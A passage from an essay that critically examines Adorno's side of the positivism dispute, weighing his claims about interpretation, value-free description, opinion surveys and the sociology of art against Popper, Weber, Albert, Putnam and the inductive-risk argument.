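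Adorno cares most about the last step, to the social order, but supports it least. In March 1968 the Polish government organised rallies against protesting students, and workers carried banners with the slogan that students should study and writers should write. Poland had no Springer press and little private industry, so such a slogan can evidently arise without a capitalist society. Adorno could answer that the Soviet bloc was also a system of domination. But then we can no longer learn anything from the hostility about exchange, the relation that was supposed to give his idea of totality its content.

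Adorno could do better by proposing a definite mechanism. Perhaps people who spend their lives at work they would not have chosen resent anyone who seems to have escaped it. In that case, hostility should be greatest among those with the dullest jobs, or among those who wanted to study and could not. Interviewers recorded schooling and occupation, so even this claim about the social order can be partly tested. It would explain much of what he wants to explain, but it is about work and resentment rather than the whole of society.

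### Reading a society in its details

Adorno regards his chain as an interpretation rather than a set of hypotheses to be tested against data. He compares this method to physiognomy, the old art of reading a person's character in his face. Interpreting a social fact primarily means seeing in it the features of the society that produced it. This goes beyond finding out what people mean by their words, because someone who tells students to get a job need not know why students annoy him so much. Adorno says that the interpreter looks for what a phenomenon has silenced, and that the history of how the phenomenon arose keeps him from making things up. In the *Neue Welt* column, what has been silenced might be the columnist's complaint about his own working life.

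Benzer (2011), in *Sociological reflection*, explains why Adorno thought observation alone was not enough. Society shapes both the thing observed and the concepts the observer applies to it, so theory has to trace both influences. For example, a sociologist who counted "student riots" from police reports would have accepted the police's view of 2 June before he began to count. This danger is real, and critical rationalists can take the same precaution, since they hold that every observation involves a theory.

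Adorno says that interpretation has to go beyond the first impression and follow the connections between the detail and the whole, sometimes correcting itself radically on the way. He also wants more exact observation. Yet he says that knowledge is by its nature exaggeration, and it is hard to know when an exaggeration needs correcting.

The students' own interpretation of the shooting shows how inferring the nature of a whole society from a single event can go wrong. Four days after Ohnesorg's death, the leaders of the Socialist German Student Union declared that a post-fascist system in West Germany had become a pre-fascist one. They took one policeman's shot as a sign of how the state would treat its opponents once it had the proposed emergency laws. Parliament passed those laws in May 1968, and West Germany remained a democracy. The students' mistake does not refute Adorno, who made the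 same kind of inference but was explaining the public's hostility.

### Blackened teeth and the jazz subject

If strict testing is the wrong standard for such readings, Adorno needs another. He asks whether a theory clarifies questions that would otherwise stay obscure, and whether it shows how different aspects of a phenomenon explain one another. He also thinks better of a theory if it connects with phenomena that are easier to study.

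One of Adorno's examples comes from the New York subway, where people kept blacking out a tooth in the dazzling smiles on advertisements. A theorist might infer that the glamour of advertising is only a substitute for satisfaction, and that passengers half sense the deception and become aggressive. Adorno concedes that this is very hard to test without an ingenious experiment. But it would help to do a fairly simple one, checking whether passengers black out politicians' teeth just as often. If they do, the aggression has little to do with glamour, and a missing tooth may just be the quickest way to make a face look silly.

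His longer example is the "jazz subject", from a 1936 essay. In jazz as he heard it, the basic rhythm stands for the demands of the collective. A figure in the music stumbles and drops out of the rhythm, then turns out to be like all the other helpless individuals and has to give himself up to rejoin them. Adorno connects this with the eccentric clown and with older films. He adds that Herta Herzog later found a similar formula in American radio serials for housewives, in which characters get into trouble and out of it again. He thinks that what listeners say about jazz can neither verify nor falsify the thesis.

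Another critic might hear a free person among equals. The soloist leaves the beat, the other players listen and answer him, and he comes back because he enjoys their company. This interpretation also makes sense of the syncopation, and it connects with jam sessions, call and response in church music, and the love of jazz among people living under dictatorships. It meets Adorno's criteria as well as his own interpretation does, yet at least one of the two must be badly wrong. Such connections are also too easy to find, since stories about heroes getting into trouble and out of it go back to the *Odyssey*.

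The criteria have some value. Darwin defended natural selection partly because it made sense of fossils, embryos and island birds together. But he also wrote that a structure formed in one species solely for the good of another would annihilate his theory. Adorno could have looked for similar evidence against his own. If jazz trained people to submit to the collective, for instance, one would expect the Nazis to have liked it, but they banned it from German radio in 1935. The ban is weak evidence against him because the Nazis had racist reasons for it, but his criteria don't require him to look for such evidence at all.

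### Popper's analysis of the situation

Popper recommended a different method in his Tübingen theses. In a situational analysis, the investigator describes a person's aims, what he knew or believed, and the institutions around him, until the action looks reasonable in those circumstances. Popper gave the example of Charlemagne, saying that with the same aims and knowledge we would presumably have acted as he did. Popper admitted that such reconstructions are oversimplified and so generally false, but they can come close to the truth, and people can criticise them and compare them with rivals.

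A West Berlin shopkeeper in June 1967, for example, wants the city to stay in Western hands. She remembers the blockade and knows that the American garrison protects her. The students march against America's war in Vietnam, and on the night of the shooting she hears a false report that they have stabbed a policeman to death. We can explain her anger by what she wants and believes, without assuming a hidden disposition. We can also test this explanation, since people who heard the correction should have been less angry than people who heard only the false report. Something similar may apply to the police. According to the Darmstadt chronology, officers beat students already under arrest when the news of the stabbing came through.

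Adorno's page omits the false report because he is looking for what lies behind immediate causes, which he regards as a pretext. That is a serious omission in an explanation of a single event. He also shows little interest in whether the shopkeeper's fears were reasonable. An analysis using Popper's method can extend beyond her shop to include Springer's market share and Cold War politics as parts of her situation.

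Popper's method does much worse with the *Neue Welt* column. Telling a dead man to pass his exams protects neither Berlin nor the taxpayer, and no plausible aim makes it reasonable. The method treats such behaviour as a departure from the model and leaves the departure unexplained. Adorno at least asks where the excess anger comes from. It would be sensible to explain as much of the hostility as possible by the situation, and then test whether dispositions such as resentment explain the rest.

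Weber's rule would permit any resulting explanation, including Adorno's. But explaining hostility may also give people a reason to stop being hostile. The shopkeeper thinks she is angry because of what students did. If she learns that they stabbed nobody, and that her anger comes more from her own fourteen-hour days, she has such a reason. She needs no new moral principle for this if she wishes not to be angry at people for something they have not done.

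## Opinion surveys: whether neutral description supports the existing order

Suppose a sociologist hired by a radio company asks 1,000 listeners whether they prefer classical or popular music, and 700 choose popular. Adorno's 1957 essay "Sociology and Empirical Research", in the volume by Adorno and colleagues, uses a similar survey, without figures, to show how a finding can be correct but misleading. He agrees that people hear music under these two headings, since anyone who turns on a radio knows at once whether he has found popular music, serious music or the background to a church service. But he thinks the result makes the division look final and even natural, when listeners have learned it from the industry that supplies the music.

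Adorno wants to know how the division came about, and whether people who listen for a category of music still hear the individual piece. The sociologist cannot find this out by asking another 1,000 listeners, because they grew up with the same programmes. If she reports the 700 votes as the public's taste, the company will play more popular music, and next year she may well count 750. The company can then justify its programmes by its listeners' taste without asking how they acquired it. Adorno describes this circle in his introduction, where he writes that when sociologists of the mass media ask only for opinions, the existing system "tacitly becomes its own norm".

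This is why Adorno calls value-free description ideology. The sociologist has recorded the answers accurately and may have no opinion about radio, yet he says that sociology of this sort "supports what exists in the over-zealous attempt to say what exists". Catanzaro (2013), in *Positivismo e ideología*, reads his attack on positivism as a critique of ideology as well as a dispute about method. This reading is right for the 1957 essay, where Adorno uses "ideology" in the strict sense of a necessary illusion. But it gives him more to prove, because it is harder to show that a belief is ideology than to find a mistake in a questionnaire.

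### Administrative research

Adorno had worked in audience research himself. In 1938 Paul Lazarsfeld, a Viennese sociologist who had emigrated to the United States, hired him to run the music section of a radio research project funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. Adorno later recalled that the project's charter confined it to the existing commercial radio system. He makes a similar complaint in the 1957 essay, where he says that people who commission studies of mass communication in America make sure researchers record only reactions within the "commercial system" and do not examine the system itself.

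The term "administrative research" comes from Lazarsfeld, who did not mean it as a criticism. His 1941 paper, *Remarks on Administrative and Critical Communications Research*, began with what researchers could already count, such as the size of radio audiences, their make-up by sex and income, and which magazine stories people read from week to week. He called research administrative if researchers did it for a public or private agency, and critical if they studied the media's role in society as a whole. He thought each kind needed the other. The paper appeared in the journal of the Institute of Social Research, the Frankfurt School's home, which was then in exile in New York. In his *Preface* to the issue, the Institute's director, Max Horkheimer (1941), thanked Lazarsfeld for restating its abstract categories in terms that empirical researchers could use. The Rockefeller Foundation, however,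 had already stopped paying for the music study.

By 1969 Adorno was using the term "administrative research" as a reproach. He calls the kinship between this research and the goals of administration almost a tautology, which is fair, since research done for administrators serves their goals. He adds that these goals often take shape independently of what individual administrators intend. In a radio company, the programme director needs a large audience and the sociologist needs her next contract. Together they narrow what people get to hear, even if nobody in the company wants to dull anyone's hearing. If this is right, honest neutrality can have the same effect as the false neutrality that Weber condemned.

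Horkheimer had already made the wider argument in a 1937 essay, included in *Critical Theory* (1972), an English edition of his essays. He argued that the facts our senses present to us are "socially preformed in two ways". Work has shaped the things people perceive, such as fields and villages, and people's ways of seeing and hearing have developed along with their ways of making a living. In the radio survey, songwriters wrote the songs to sell, and the listeners learned how to listen from similar songs.

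Horkheimer also wrote that a scholar's achievements help to conserve and renew the existing state of affairs, whatever fine names he gives his work. He included natural scientists, though he granted that their kind of theory could also be of use in a juster society. He even mentioned that this kind of theory helped to break up the old order when the middle class was rising under feudalism. That admission damages his claim, because if scientists with the same idea of theory undermined one society and later preserved another, we cannot infer the effect of their work from its form and have to look at who used it and for what.

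### Categories, uses and silence

Adorno conflates three claims: researchers may use categories that take the existing order for granted, their findings may serve the people who run it, and researchers may make that order look natural by not mentioning alternatives. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each would need different evidence.

Prestige, the example from his discussion of reification, is Adorno's best case of a loaded category. To show that a category distorts something, and not only that it has a social origin, one would have to apply rival categories to the same people and find that one reveals something the other hides. For example, a researcher who had recorded people's place in the chain of command as well as their prestige could check which better predicts who keeps their job in a slump.

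The radio sociologist could play her listeners twenty recordings without titles and let them sort the pieces as they liked. If they sorted by mood or speed, the questionnaire had imposed its two categories on them. If they sorted the pieces into classical and popular, they had come to think in those categories themselves. Adorno expects the second result, so his complaint about this survey cannot be that the categories misdescribe the audience.

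Adorno also objects to how pollsters measure opinion. They count every opinion equally, as elections count votes, although the owner of a radio station has more influence over its programmes than a thousand listeners. They also define words such as "conservatism" by the answers to their own questions, and so decide by definition what they are measuring. These dangers are real, but researchers can deal with them by ordinary means. They can interview station owners separately, and they can reject a test of conservatism if people who score high on it keep voting for the left.

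To show that findings serve the people in charge, a critic needs to know who paid for the research, who saw the results and what those people did next. The American sociologist Todd Gitlin made the charge in this form in the 1970s. In *Media Sociology*, he argued that Lazarsfeld and his school looked for short-term, measurable effects on individuals and concluded that the media were not very important in forming public opinion. He argued that by failing to ask other questions, they made themselves useful to the networks, market research firms and political candidates. A network that wants to avoid regulation would welcome the finding that it has little influence.

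But a finding that is useful to one side may also be useful to the other. If 400 of the 1,000 listeners want an evening without advertisements, the company may withhold the report, whereas campaigners for public radio would publish it. It therefore matters a great deal who can afford a survey and who is allowed to read it. Adorno admits that people can misuse any social theory. He thinks positivism lends itself to misuse more than others because its content is so indefinite, and he says that since the Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto, positivist sceptics have come to terms with whatever power exists, even Mussolini's. To show that positivism is more open to misuse, he would need to compare it with other theories, and the obvious comparison does not favour him. When he wrote this, officials in East Germany were defending a dictatorship with a theory full of value judgements. Adorno knew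 this, and complains in the same introduction that official Marxists reprimand anyone who criticises the dominant system.

The claim about silence is a claim about readers, and it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give half of a group of readers the bare result of the radio survey, and the other half the same result with a page on how broadcasters came to separate the two kinds of music. They would then ask everyone whether radio could be organised differently. Adorno offers no such evidence, but the claim is plausible. If a teacher ranks her pupils every week for ten years and never mentions that some schools do without ranks, most of the pupils will probably come to think that schools need ranks. But the extra page in the radio test would correct this kind of impression, and it contains only more description.

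### The Group Experiment

Hansen (2004), in *Adorno and Social Physiognomics*, disputes several critics who say that Adorno had no interest in empirical sociology. The 1957 essay supports Hansen. In it, Adorno says that strict investigations can refute sweeping theories, such as the philosopher Max Scheler's assertions about how the lower classes think. He wants researchers to compare people's opinions with the facts of their situation, because they can study ideology in the gap between the two. In the introduction he adds that respondents often favour democracy in the abstract but oppose it on concrete questions, and that empirical researchers already look for the source of such contradictions.

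Adorno's Institute had tried something similar soon after its return to Frankfurt. Polls for the American authorities suggested that Nazi attitudes were fading in West Germany. The Institute doubted that people tell an interviewer what they tell each other on a train, so in the winter of 1950–51 it held group discussions instead, with money from the American High Commission. More than 1,600 people took part in over 120 groups, often made up of people with a shared background, such as students or refugees. Friedrich Pollock edited the 1955 report, which is available in English in *Group experiment and other writings* (Pollock and Adorno, 2011).

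Each discussion began with a recorded letter from Sergeant Colburn, a soldier in the occupation forces whom the Institute had invented. Colburn found the Germans likeable and hard-working, but complained that they pitied themselves and would not face what they had done under Hitler. The participants used false names and talked freely, and the transcripts ran to more than 6,000 pages. Researchers classified the statements by topic and attitude. Roughly two thirds of those who spoke about democracy were ambivalent about it, and about half of those who spoke about German guilt rejected any share in it.

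In *Guilt and Defense*, his long analysis of the statements about guilt, Adorno went through the arguments people used to fend off guilt, such as setting the bombing of German cities against the death camps. He also gave separate chapters to the ambivalent and the open-minded.

In 1957 the social psychologist Peter Hofstätter attacked the report. He doubted that people reveal their real convictions when provoked, and on his reading of the tables only a small minority was hostile to democracy. He also thought the study amounted to accusing a whole people. He wrote that no individual was emotionally capable of keeping the annihilation of a million human beings constantly in view. Adorno answered that the victims had had to take the horror of Auschwitz upon themselves, not the people who preferred to know nothing of it. He accused Hofstätter of calling the method worthless so that he could deny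 its findings.

Adorno's answer about the victims is morally hard to resist, but neither it nor the accusation shows how many Germans held each view. The size of the minority depends partly on how one counts participants who said nothing. If 60 out of 100 participants speak about guilt and 30 of them reject it, those 30 are half of the speakers but less than a third of all participants, and nobody knows what the other 40 think.

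Hofstätter's point about provocation is a good one, and Adorno makes a similar complaint himself. In the 1957 essay he compares a standard questionnaire to a cafeteria, because people can choose only from what the researchers offer. A reproachful letter also shapes the reactions to it. The Institute could have measured this effect by playing a purely friendly letter to half of the groups and counting how many excuses came up anyway. Still, the letter cannot have produced all the excuses, because some speakers defended themselves with arguments that Colburn had given them no occasion to use and that they had presumably used before.

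The categories also needed checking. One of them, "defence", is a psychoanalytic term for keeping a painful truth out of mind. An apprentice who was eleven when the war ended and says he is not guilty is right, and a researcher who classifies his remark as defence has assumed what the research was meant to discover. Adorno's claim that categories can prejudge a result therefore also applies to critical research.

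Olick and Perrin (2010), who translated the study, call it ambitious but "questionable in its findings" in *Non-Public Opinion*. That seems a fair judgment of the percentages but a little harsh on the transcripts. Another study, *Collective Memory and Nonpublic Opinion* (2023), recommends the experiment as a model for scholars of collective memory, who tend to reify what they study. The transcripts show people working out a view of the past together, which a table of individual answers does not show.

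Interviews and group discussions gave different pictures of the same population, which lends some support to Adorno's view that researchers can miss much because of their method. The study lends less support to his claim about whom findings serve. An occupying power paid for it, and the researchers coded and counted like any other pollsters, yet the result did not reassure people who wanted to leave the Nazi period behind.

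### The F-scale

*The Authoritarian Personality* (1950) is the more famous example, although Fahrenberg and Steiner (2004), in *Adorno und die Autoritäre Persönlichkeit*, find that Adorno's part in the research of 1945–46 was less central than people often assume. In the 1957 essay, Adorno praises indirect methods, which can reveal attitudes that people don't state openly. The book's F-scale (F for fascism) is such a method. Respondents rated statements from −3 to +3, including one that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn. None of the statements mentioned Jews, but people who agreed with them also tended to agree with antisemitic statements.

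The scale always counted agreement as authoritarian, so a polite person who agreed with whatever researchers put in front of him would also score high. In 1955 the psychologist Bernard Bass reversed the statements and found that this habit of agreeing explained a good part of the scores. A year earlier, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley had pointed out that people with less schooling scored higher, so education might explain some of the link with prejudice. Edward Shils, who had introduced Weber's essays to English readers, objected that *The Authoritarian Personality* looked for authoritarians only on the right. EBSCO's reference entry *Adorno's Authoritarian Personality* still lists the omission of left-wing authoritarianism among the main criticisms. Bob Altemeyer, a Canadian psychologist, later balanced the statements in his own scale and still found that high scorers were more prejudiced.

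Shils was in effect making Adorno's own complaint about categories against Adorno and his co-authors. The critics found the faults by reversing some statements and comparing people with the same schooling. They did not need a theory of society as a whole to do this, which is awkward for Adorno's wider argument.

### When people act on a description

A reader may still think that the radio company's circle is real, and that something similar happens whenever people publish facts about society. Horkheimer suggested this in 1937, when he wrote that the world we judge is largely the product of human activity, and that the ideas guiding this activity also help us recognise the result. In 2003 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo published a study of a case where this seems to have happened within a few years.

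An option is a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price up to a fixed date. In 1973, the year an options exchange opened in Chicago, the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost under certain assumptions. At first, actual prices often differed widely from the formula's. But traders began to carry sheets of calculated prices, which Black sold by subscription. If the sheet gave $5 for an option that was selling at $6, they sold it, and their sales pushed the price down towards $5. By the later 1970s the typical difference was only about 2 per cent. MacKenzie and Millo concluded that the theory had helped to create the market it described.

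After the crash of October 1987, option prices moved away from the formula again in a regular pattern, as buyers paid extra for protection against another crash. This makes it less likely that prices fit the formula closely in the 1970s just because it had been correct all along and traders took a few years to catch up. The traders' use of the sheets is also documented.

Publishing a description can change its object in this way only if people see the description and act on it in ways that affect the object. The radio survey meets these conditions if the company plans its programmes by the results. A 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found evidence of a similar effect. They let about 14,000 visitors to a website listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some groups of visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song. In those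 groups the popular songs became more popular still, and different groups produced different hits, though the best songs rarely did badly. So Adorno was probably right that telling people what an audience likes can change what it likes.

Many descriptions do not meet the conditions. A historian who counts the bankruptcies of 1873 cannot cause another one. A description can also change a thing without preserving it. The option formula helped build a new market, and a false report of trouble can ruin a sound bank. MacKenzie and Millo make a causal claim about one formula and give evidence of how it worked. Adorno would need the same kind of evidence for each survey he wants to call ideology.

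### Factory inspectors, Booth and Kinsey

In the preface to *Capital*, Marx praised the English factory inspectors as free from partisanship and wished that Germany had officials like them. The inspectors worked for the British state and had no wish to abolish capitalism, but Marx took page after page on hours and accidents from their reports, and campaigners for a shorter working day used them too. Even Germany's poor statistics, Marx wrote, raised the veil just far enough to show the Medusa's head. Adorno used the same image in 1957, when he wrote that a social science that splits people into atoms is the Medusan mirror of a society that has already split them.

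Charles Booth, a wealthy shipowner, found around 1890 that some 30 per cent of Londoners lived in poverty. He traced it to low or irregular earnings far more often than to drink. His categories were far from neutral, since he described his lowest class as loafers and semi-criminals, but the figures still gave reformers an argument. Booth later campaigned for old-age pensions, which Parliament introduced in 1908.

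The inspectors' tables might well have changed nothing without Marx's theory or a political movement, as a defender of Adorno might argue, but by the same reasoning tables alone do not preserve a society either. A more reasonable complaint is that governments and large companies have more staff to read statistics and more power to act on them, so they will benefit from neutral figures more often than their opponents will. This is a good reason to publish the figures, but a poor reason to ask statisticians to judge what they count.

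The radio survey shows that honest neutrality can sometimes support the existing order, as false neutrality does, and the inspectors' reports show that it need not. One of Adorno's own examples also supports Weber. The American zoologist Alfred Kinsey and his assistants asked thousands of people about their sex lives and deliberately did not judge the answers. Their figures suggested that many people privately did what public morality condemned. Adorno defends this research in the 1957 essay and calls the indignant protests against it the most powerful argument for Kinsey. The protests also count against Adorno's charge against neutral description, because people rarely get so angry at a description that helps to keep things as they are.

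## The sociology of art: whether describing requires judging

Neutral description may be impossible, even if it often does no harm. Adorno argues in his introduction that nobody can describe society without judging it, because valuing is already part of making a judgement. He uses the sociology of art as his example.

### Hits and string quartets

Suppose a sociologist plays a dance song and a late Beethoven quartet to 1,000 people, and 600 like the song while 50 like the quartet. She counts the likes and says that the quality of the music is not her concern. Adorno objects that she can't learn the social significance of the likes from a head count. She doesn't learn whether the music industry has manipulated her listeners, or whether each composer followed his own musical ideas or calculated his effect on an audience. These are facts about society, and Adorno thinks she can discover them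 only if she can tell an honest and significant work from kitsch.

He had already made this case against the German sociologist Alphons Silbermann, who wanted the sociology of art to confine itself to people's experience of art. Adorno (1967), in *Teze k sociologii umění*, a Czech translation of his theses, again traces listeners' reactions to causes such as "plugging", the relentless promotion that turns a song into a hit. He adds that a great work with hardly any audience is as much a social fact as a hit, and that a sociologist who measures only effects will miss it.

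But the sociologist can discover plugging without judging the song. She needs to know what the publisher paid and how often the song was played, and to compare it with similar songs that nobody promoted. A publisher could plug Beethoven, and plenty of bad songs get no promotion, so manipulation and quality can vary independently. Letters, drafts and test audiences would also help her find out whether a composer calculated his effects.

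The neglected masterpiece is a harder case for the sociologist, because she has to know that it is a masterpiece. She could ask musicians which works they rank highest and report that few people listen to them. But to explain why the audience is small, she needs to know what the music is like. Adorno says that one can state the difference between a late Beethoven quartet and a hit in quite technical terms, and he defines quality, to begin with, as the fitness of aesthetic means to aesthetic ends. She might compare how far each piece develops its opening theme. Someone bored by Beethoven could check her comparison, so it would pass Weber's test that a proof must convince people who don't share the author's ideals.

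Weber himself thought that even a purely empirical historian of art must be able to evaluate works of art. He only asked historians to keep their verdict on a cathedral separate from their account of how its builders solved the problem of the vault.

In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel takes up the charge that social scientists' values colour their findings and their assessment of evidence. He separates judgements that characterise a thing from judgements that appraise it. A physiologist who calls an animal anaemic measures its blood against a standard of health, but she has not said whether its condition is good or bad, and a researcher who needs anaemic rats would welcome the diagnosis. Similarly, a record producer who prefers calculated songs may call one "calculated for effect" and mean it as praise. He can probably tell a calculated song from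 an honest one better than most critics can, since his living depends on the difference.

Adorno's example therefore establishes that the sociologist needs to discriminate between works. It does not establish that she has to prefer the better ones.

### From relevance to judgement

Adorno also has a more general argument, which does not depend on music. He scatters it over several pages, but it can be set out in order:

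1. A sociologist has to decide which facts are relevant, and relevance is a value.
2. Her objectivity is also a value, as Popper concedes.
3. When she asserts something she takes it to be true, and a true judgement counts as better than a false one.
4. Valuing is therefore part of judging, and she could not remove it without ceasing to judge.
5. So she cannot establish what a society is like and leave it to others to judge the society.

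Adorno states the first four steps more or less in this form, and he needs the fifth for the argument to count against Weber. He says that the dichotomy between value and value freedom is untenable, "and not the one or the other". A sociologist who starts from the principle that music should ennoble people, and grades every song by it, brings in a standard from outside. Adorno thinks she is as mistaken as one who only counts likes. He also does not want to revive Max Scheler's theory that values form a fixed order which people can perceive.

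Adorno even distrusts the word "value". He says philosophers took it from economics in the nineteenth century, probably through Hermann Lotze, and that it is a reification that treats goodness as a kind of price. Kant, who contrasted dignity with price, had no use for such a concept. This history may be right, but it does little to undermine the distinction between facts and values, since David Hume pointed out the gap between "is" and "ought" in 1740, long before Lotze and without the economists' term. Albert answered that the charge of reification might fit careless authors, but not Weber, Popper or himself.

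### Popper's anthropologist

In his Tübingen theses, Popper conceded that we cannot take away a scientist's value judgements without destroying him as a human being and as a scientist, and that nobody achieves anything in pure science without passion. He also called the unconditional demand for value freedom paradoxical, because value freedom is itself a value. Popper did not think this argument very important, but Adorno thought it far more so, and praised Popper for being less dogmatic about value freedom than most German sociologists since Weber.

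Popper answered the paradox by distinguishing scientific values, such as truth, relevance, explanatory power, simplicity and precision, from extra-scientific ones, such as human welfare, national defence or personal wealth. Scientists cannot get rid of the second kind, but they can criticise each other for confusing the two, for example by accepting a theory because it would be good for industry. He regarded this as a task that never ends. He thought that science owes its objectivity to this criticism among rivals, and that individual scientists are as partisan as anyone else.

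On this reply, the first four steps are right but the fifth doesn't follow from them. An accurate chart of a harbour is better, as a chart, than an inaccurate one, whether the captain using it wants to deliver grain or lay mines. The person who draws it has to care about accuracy and about which rocks matter to ships, but not about what happens to the town.

Adorno complains that Popper takes back part of what he had conceded. Adorno points out that if removing a scientist's values would destroy him as a scientist, then values belong to the concept of science and not only to the psychology of scientists. I think he is right, in the sense that a person who does not care whether his results are true is not doing science.

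 But all the values he gains in this way come from Popper's scientific list.

Popper told a story at Tübingen that supports Adorno rather better. At a four-day conference he had attended, a social anthropologist kept silent until the others were deep in discussion, then explained that he had come to study their "verbal behaviour". He had watched who tried to dominate the group and how the others resisted, and he had not always followed what they were saying. When Popper asked whether some arguments might be valid and others invalid, the anthropologist replied that following the arguments would have endangered his objectivity, a position Popper thought absurd.

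Suppose a physicist at this conference gave way because a biologist had found a mistake in his reasoning. An observer who ignored the reasoning would probably write that the biologist had dominated the physicist, and would be wrong about the cause. To describe the episode correctly, the observer has to judge the argument. Similarly, a historian of Berlin in June 1967 has to know that the police announcement of a stabbing was false, and nobody can call a belief ideology without judging it false. Adorno is therefore right that describing thinking people often requires judging what they think.

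Art is a weaker case than argument, because people agree about the validity of a proof much more often than about the quality of a song. Even with argument, the observer who finds the biologist's argument sound has not judged the biologist's goal, which may be to develop a nerve gas.

### Albert's three questions

As Paitlová (2013) explains in *Hans Albert a problém hodnotové neutrality vědy*, Albert also separated three questions about values in social science: how far scientists should study people's values, how far their research rests on values of their own, and whether the statements they arrive at should include value judgements. He applied the principle of value freedom only to those statements.

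The sociologist with the two recordings illustrates all three. She may report that 600 people prefer the dance song, which is a statement about other people's values. She may have chosen the topic because she worries about the music industry, and she follows sampling rules because she wants a true result. If she then writes that radio stations ought to play more Beethoven, she has made a value judgement, which Albert would say does not belong among her findings.

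The values in Adorno's first three steps (relevance, objectivity and the preference for truth) all belong to the basis of research. Albert never denied that research has such a basis, and he thought that people could discuss it rationally. Adorno's fifth step requires this basis to put value judgements into the results, and Albert denied only that it does. Weber's definition of value judgements in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* supports much the same distinction. He meant practical evaluations, as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, of things we can influence. "A true statement is better than a false one" does not evaluate the radio programme, or anything else that the sociologist describes.

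In 1964 Albert complained that Adorno had dismissed the whole problem of value as falsely posed without referring to any definite formulation of it. Adorno replied that those who had set up the dichotomy since Weber were to blame for the abstractness. This is a weak answer, because Albert had published more definite formulations that Adorno could have attacked. Albert's exchange with Habermas had a similar problem. According to *Wertfreiheit und Rechtfertigung von Normen im Positivismusstreit* (1972), the two men talked at cross-purposes, since Albert was defending a science without value judgements while Habermas was mainly concerned with its value basis.

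In *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, Hammersley (2017) defends Weber on this point, arguing that sociologists rejected value neutrality largely because of misconceptions and that supporters of a normative sociology rarely face its fundamental problems.

Albert's distinction works only if the values underlying research do not enter its results. Later philosophers have given reasons to doubt that this is always the case.

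### Cruel emperors and kitsch

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed the word "cruel". A historian may write that an emperor was exceptionally cruel, or that the cruelties of his regime provoked rebellions. In doing so, the historian describes the emperor, helps to explain the rebellions, and also criticises him. Philosophers call such concepts thick, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which convey little about what a thing is like. "Kitsch", "manipulation" and "honest" are also thick, and Adorno relies on all three.

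If social scientists need thick concepts, their findings will include value judgements. A follower of Albert can reply that we can split such a concept into a description and an evaluation. "Cruel" would then mean something like "causes great suffering deliberately or without caring", plus disapproval, and the historian could keep the description and drop the disapproval.

Putnam doubted that anyone can separate what "cruel" describes from the judgment it expresses. A dentist who drilled teeth before anaesthetics existed deliberately caused great pain, but he was not cruel. A teacher who mocks a stammering pupil may be cruel even if the boy hides his distress. We could add clauses to a descriptive definition of "cruel" to cover these cases, but we would choose them by asking what is cruel. According to this argument, someone who saw no point in condemning cruelty would not know how to apply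 the word to a new case.

A person can understand the point of condemning something without condemning it, which is a problem for this argument. A sadist who wants to be cruel needs to know exactly what counts as cruelty, including how it differs from painful but well-meant acts such as dentistry. An atheist who has lived among believers can learn to recognise blasphemy as reliably as they do. So the historian needs to understand the outlook behind the word "cruel", but she could apply the word correctly without sharing that outlook.

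Putnam's example does show that avoiding a thick word will not by itself make an account neutral. If the emperor had prisoners blinded for his amusement and the historian writes of "firm measures", she has misled her readers. She can instead write, accurately and without any moral term, that he had 300 prisoners blinded and laughed. Most readers will condemn him at once, but that is because they already object to blinding people for fun. Weber would have had no complaint about that sentence unless she had picked out the worst day of an otherwise mild reign.

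Thick concepts therefore make it harder to keep evaluation out of findings than Albert's division suggests, especially where no neutral word exists. But they do not establish Adorno's fifth step, because the sadist and the historian can agree on every fact about the emperor.

### How sure a scientist has to be

The argument from inductive risk is more damaging to Popper's separation of values. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept one risk being wrong. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

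Suppose a toxicologist thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a weedkiller causes cancer. If she reports that it is safe, the government will allow it, and 200 people will die if it does cause cancer. If she reports that it is unsafe, the government will ban it, and farmers will needlessly lose $50 million if it is harmless. Reporting "safe" would lead to an expected 10 deaths (5 per cent of 200), and reporting "unsafe" to an expected loss of $47.5 million (95 per cent of $50 million). If she considers only these outcomes, she should report "safe" only if she thinks preventing a death is worth less than $4.75 million. Two toxicologists can agree on all the evidence and still write opposite reports because they disagree about how much preventing a death is worth.

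The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that she should report the 5 per cent and let the government decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and said that she would still have to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent, which she could also be wrong about.

In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas gave the argument a more practical form. She discussed studies in which researchers fed dioxin to rats and looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Some slides were unclear, and experts who later examined the same slides disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting doubtful slides as tumours tends to overstate the danger, and counting them as healthy tends to understate it. A pathologist has to choose how to count them before anyone can calculate a probability.

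She could publish both counts. But a study with twenty such choices, each with two options, has more than a million combinations, and no government will read them all. Laboratories can agree on conventions beforehand, but whoever chooses the conventions should have some idea of which mistakes are worse.

Schurz (2024), in *Hypothetical value judgements*, nevertheless defends value neutrality. He agrees that scientists should try to make their knowledge serve the values of the people who use it, but says its justification should not depend on non-scientific values. He would still allow some value statements in science. The toxicologist could follow this advice by writing that anyone who would pay more than $4.75 million to prevent a death should treat the weedkiller as unsafe. This seems the best policy for the final report, where one figure matters and the reader can supply it, but it helps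 much less with the slides.

Unlike the preference for truth, inductive risk thus gives Adorno a way for moral values to influence which results scientists accept. However, the values affect only how much evidence is enough. Douglas insists that they must not take the place of evidence, so a pathologist may not call a slide healthy because she would like dioxin to be harmless. The argument is also strongest where people will act on a result and a mistake would hurt someone. Hardly anybody will suffer if the sociologist of music overestimates the audience for Beethoven by 2 per cent, yet Adorno's conclusion was supposed to hold for every judgement about society.

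### Avoidable hunger

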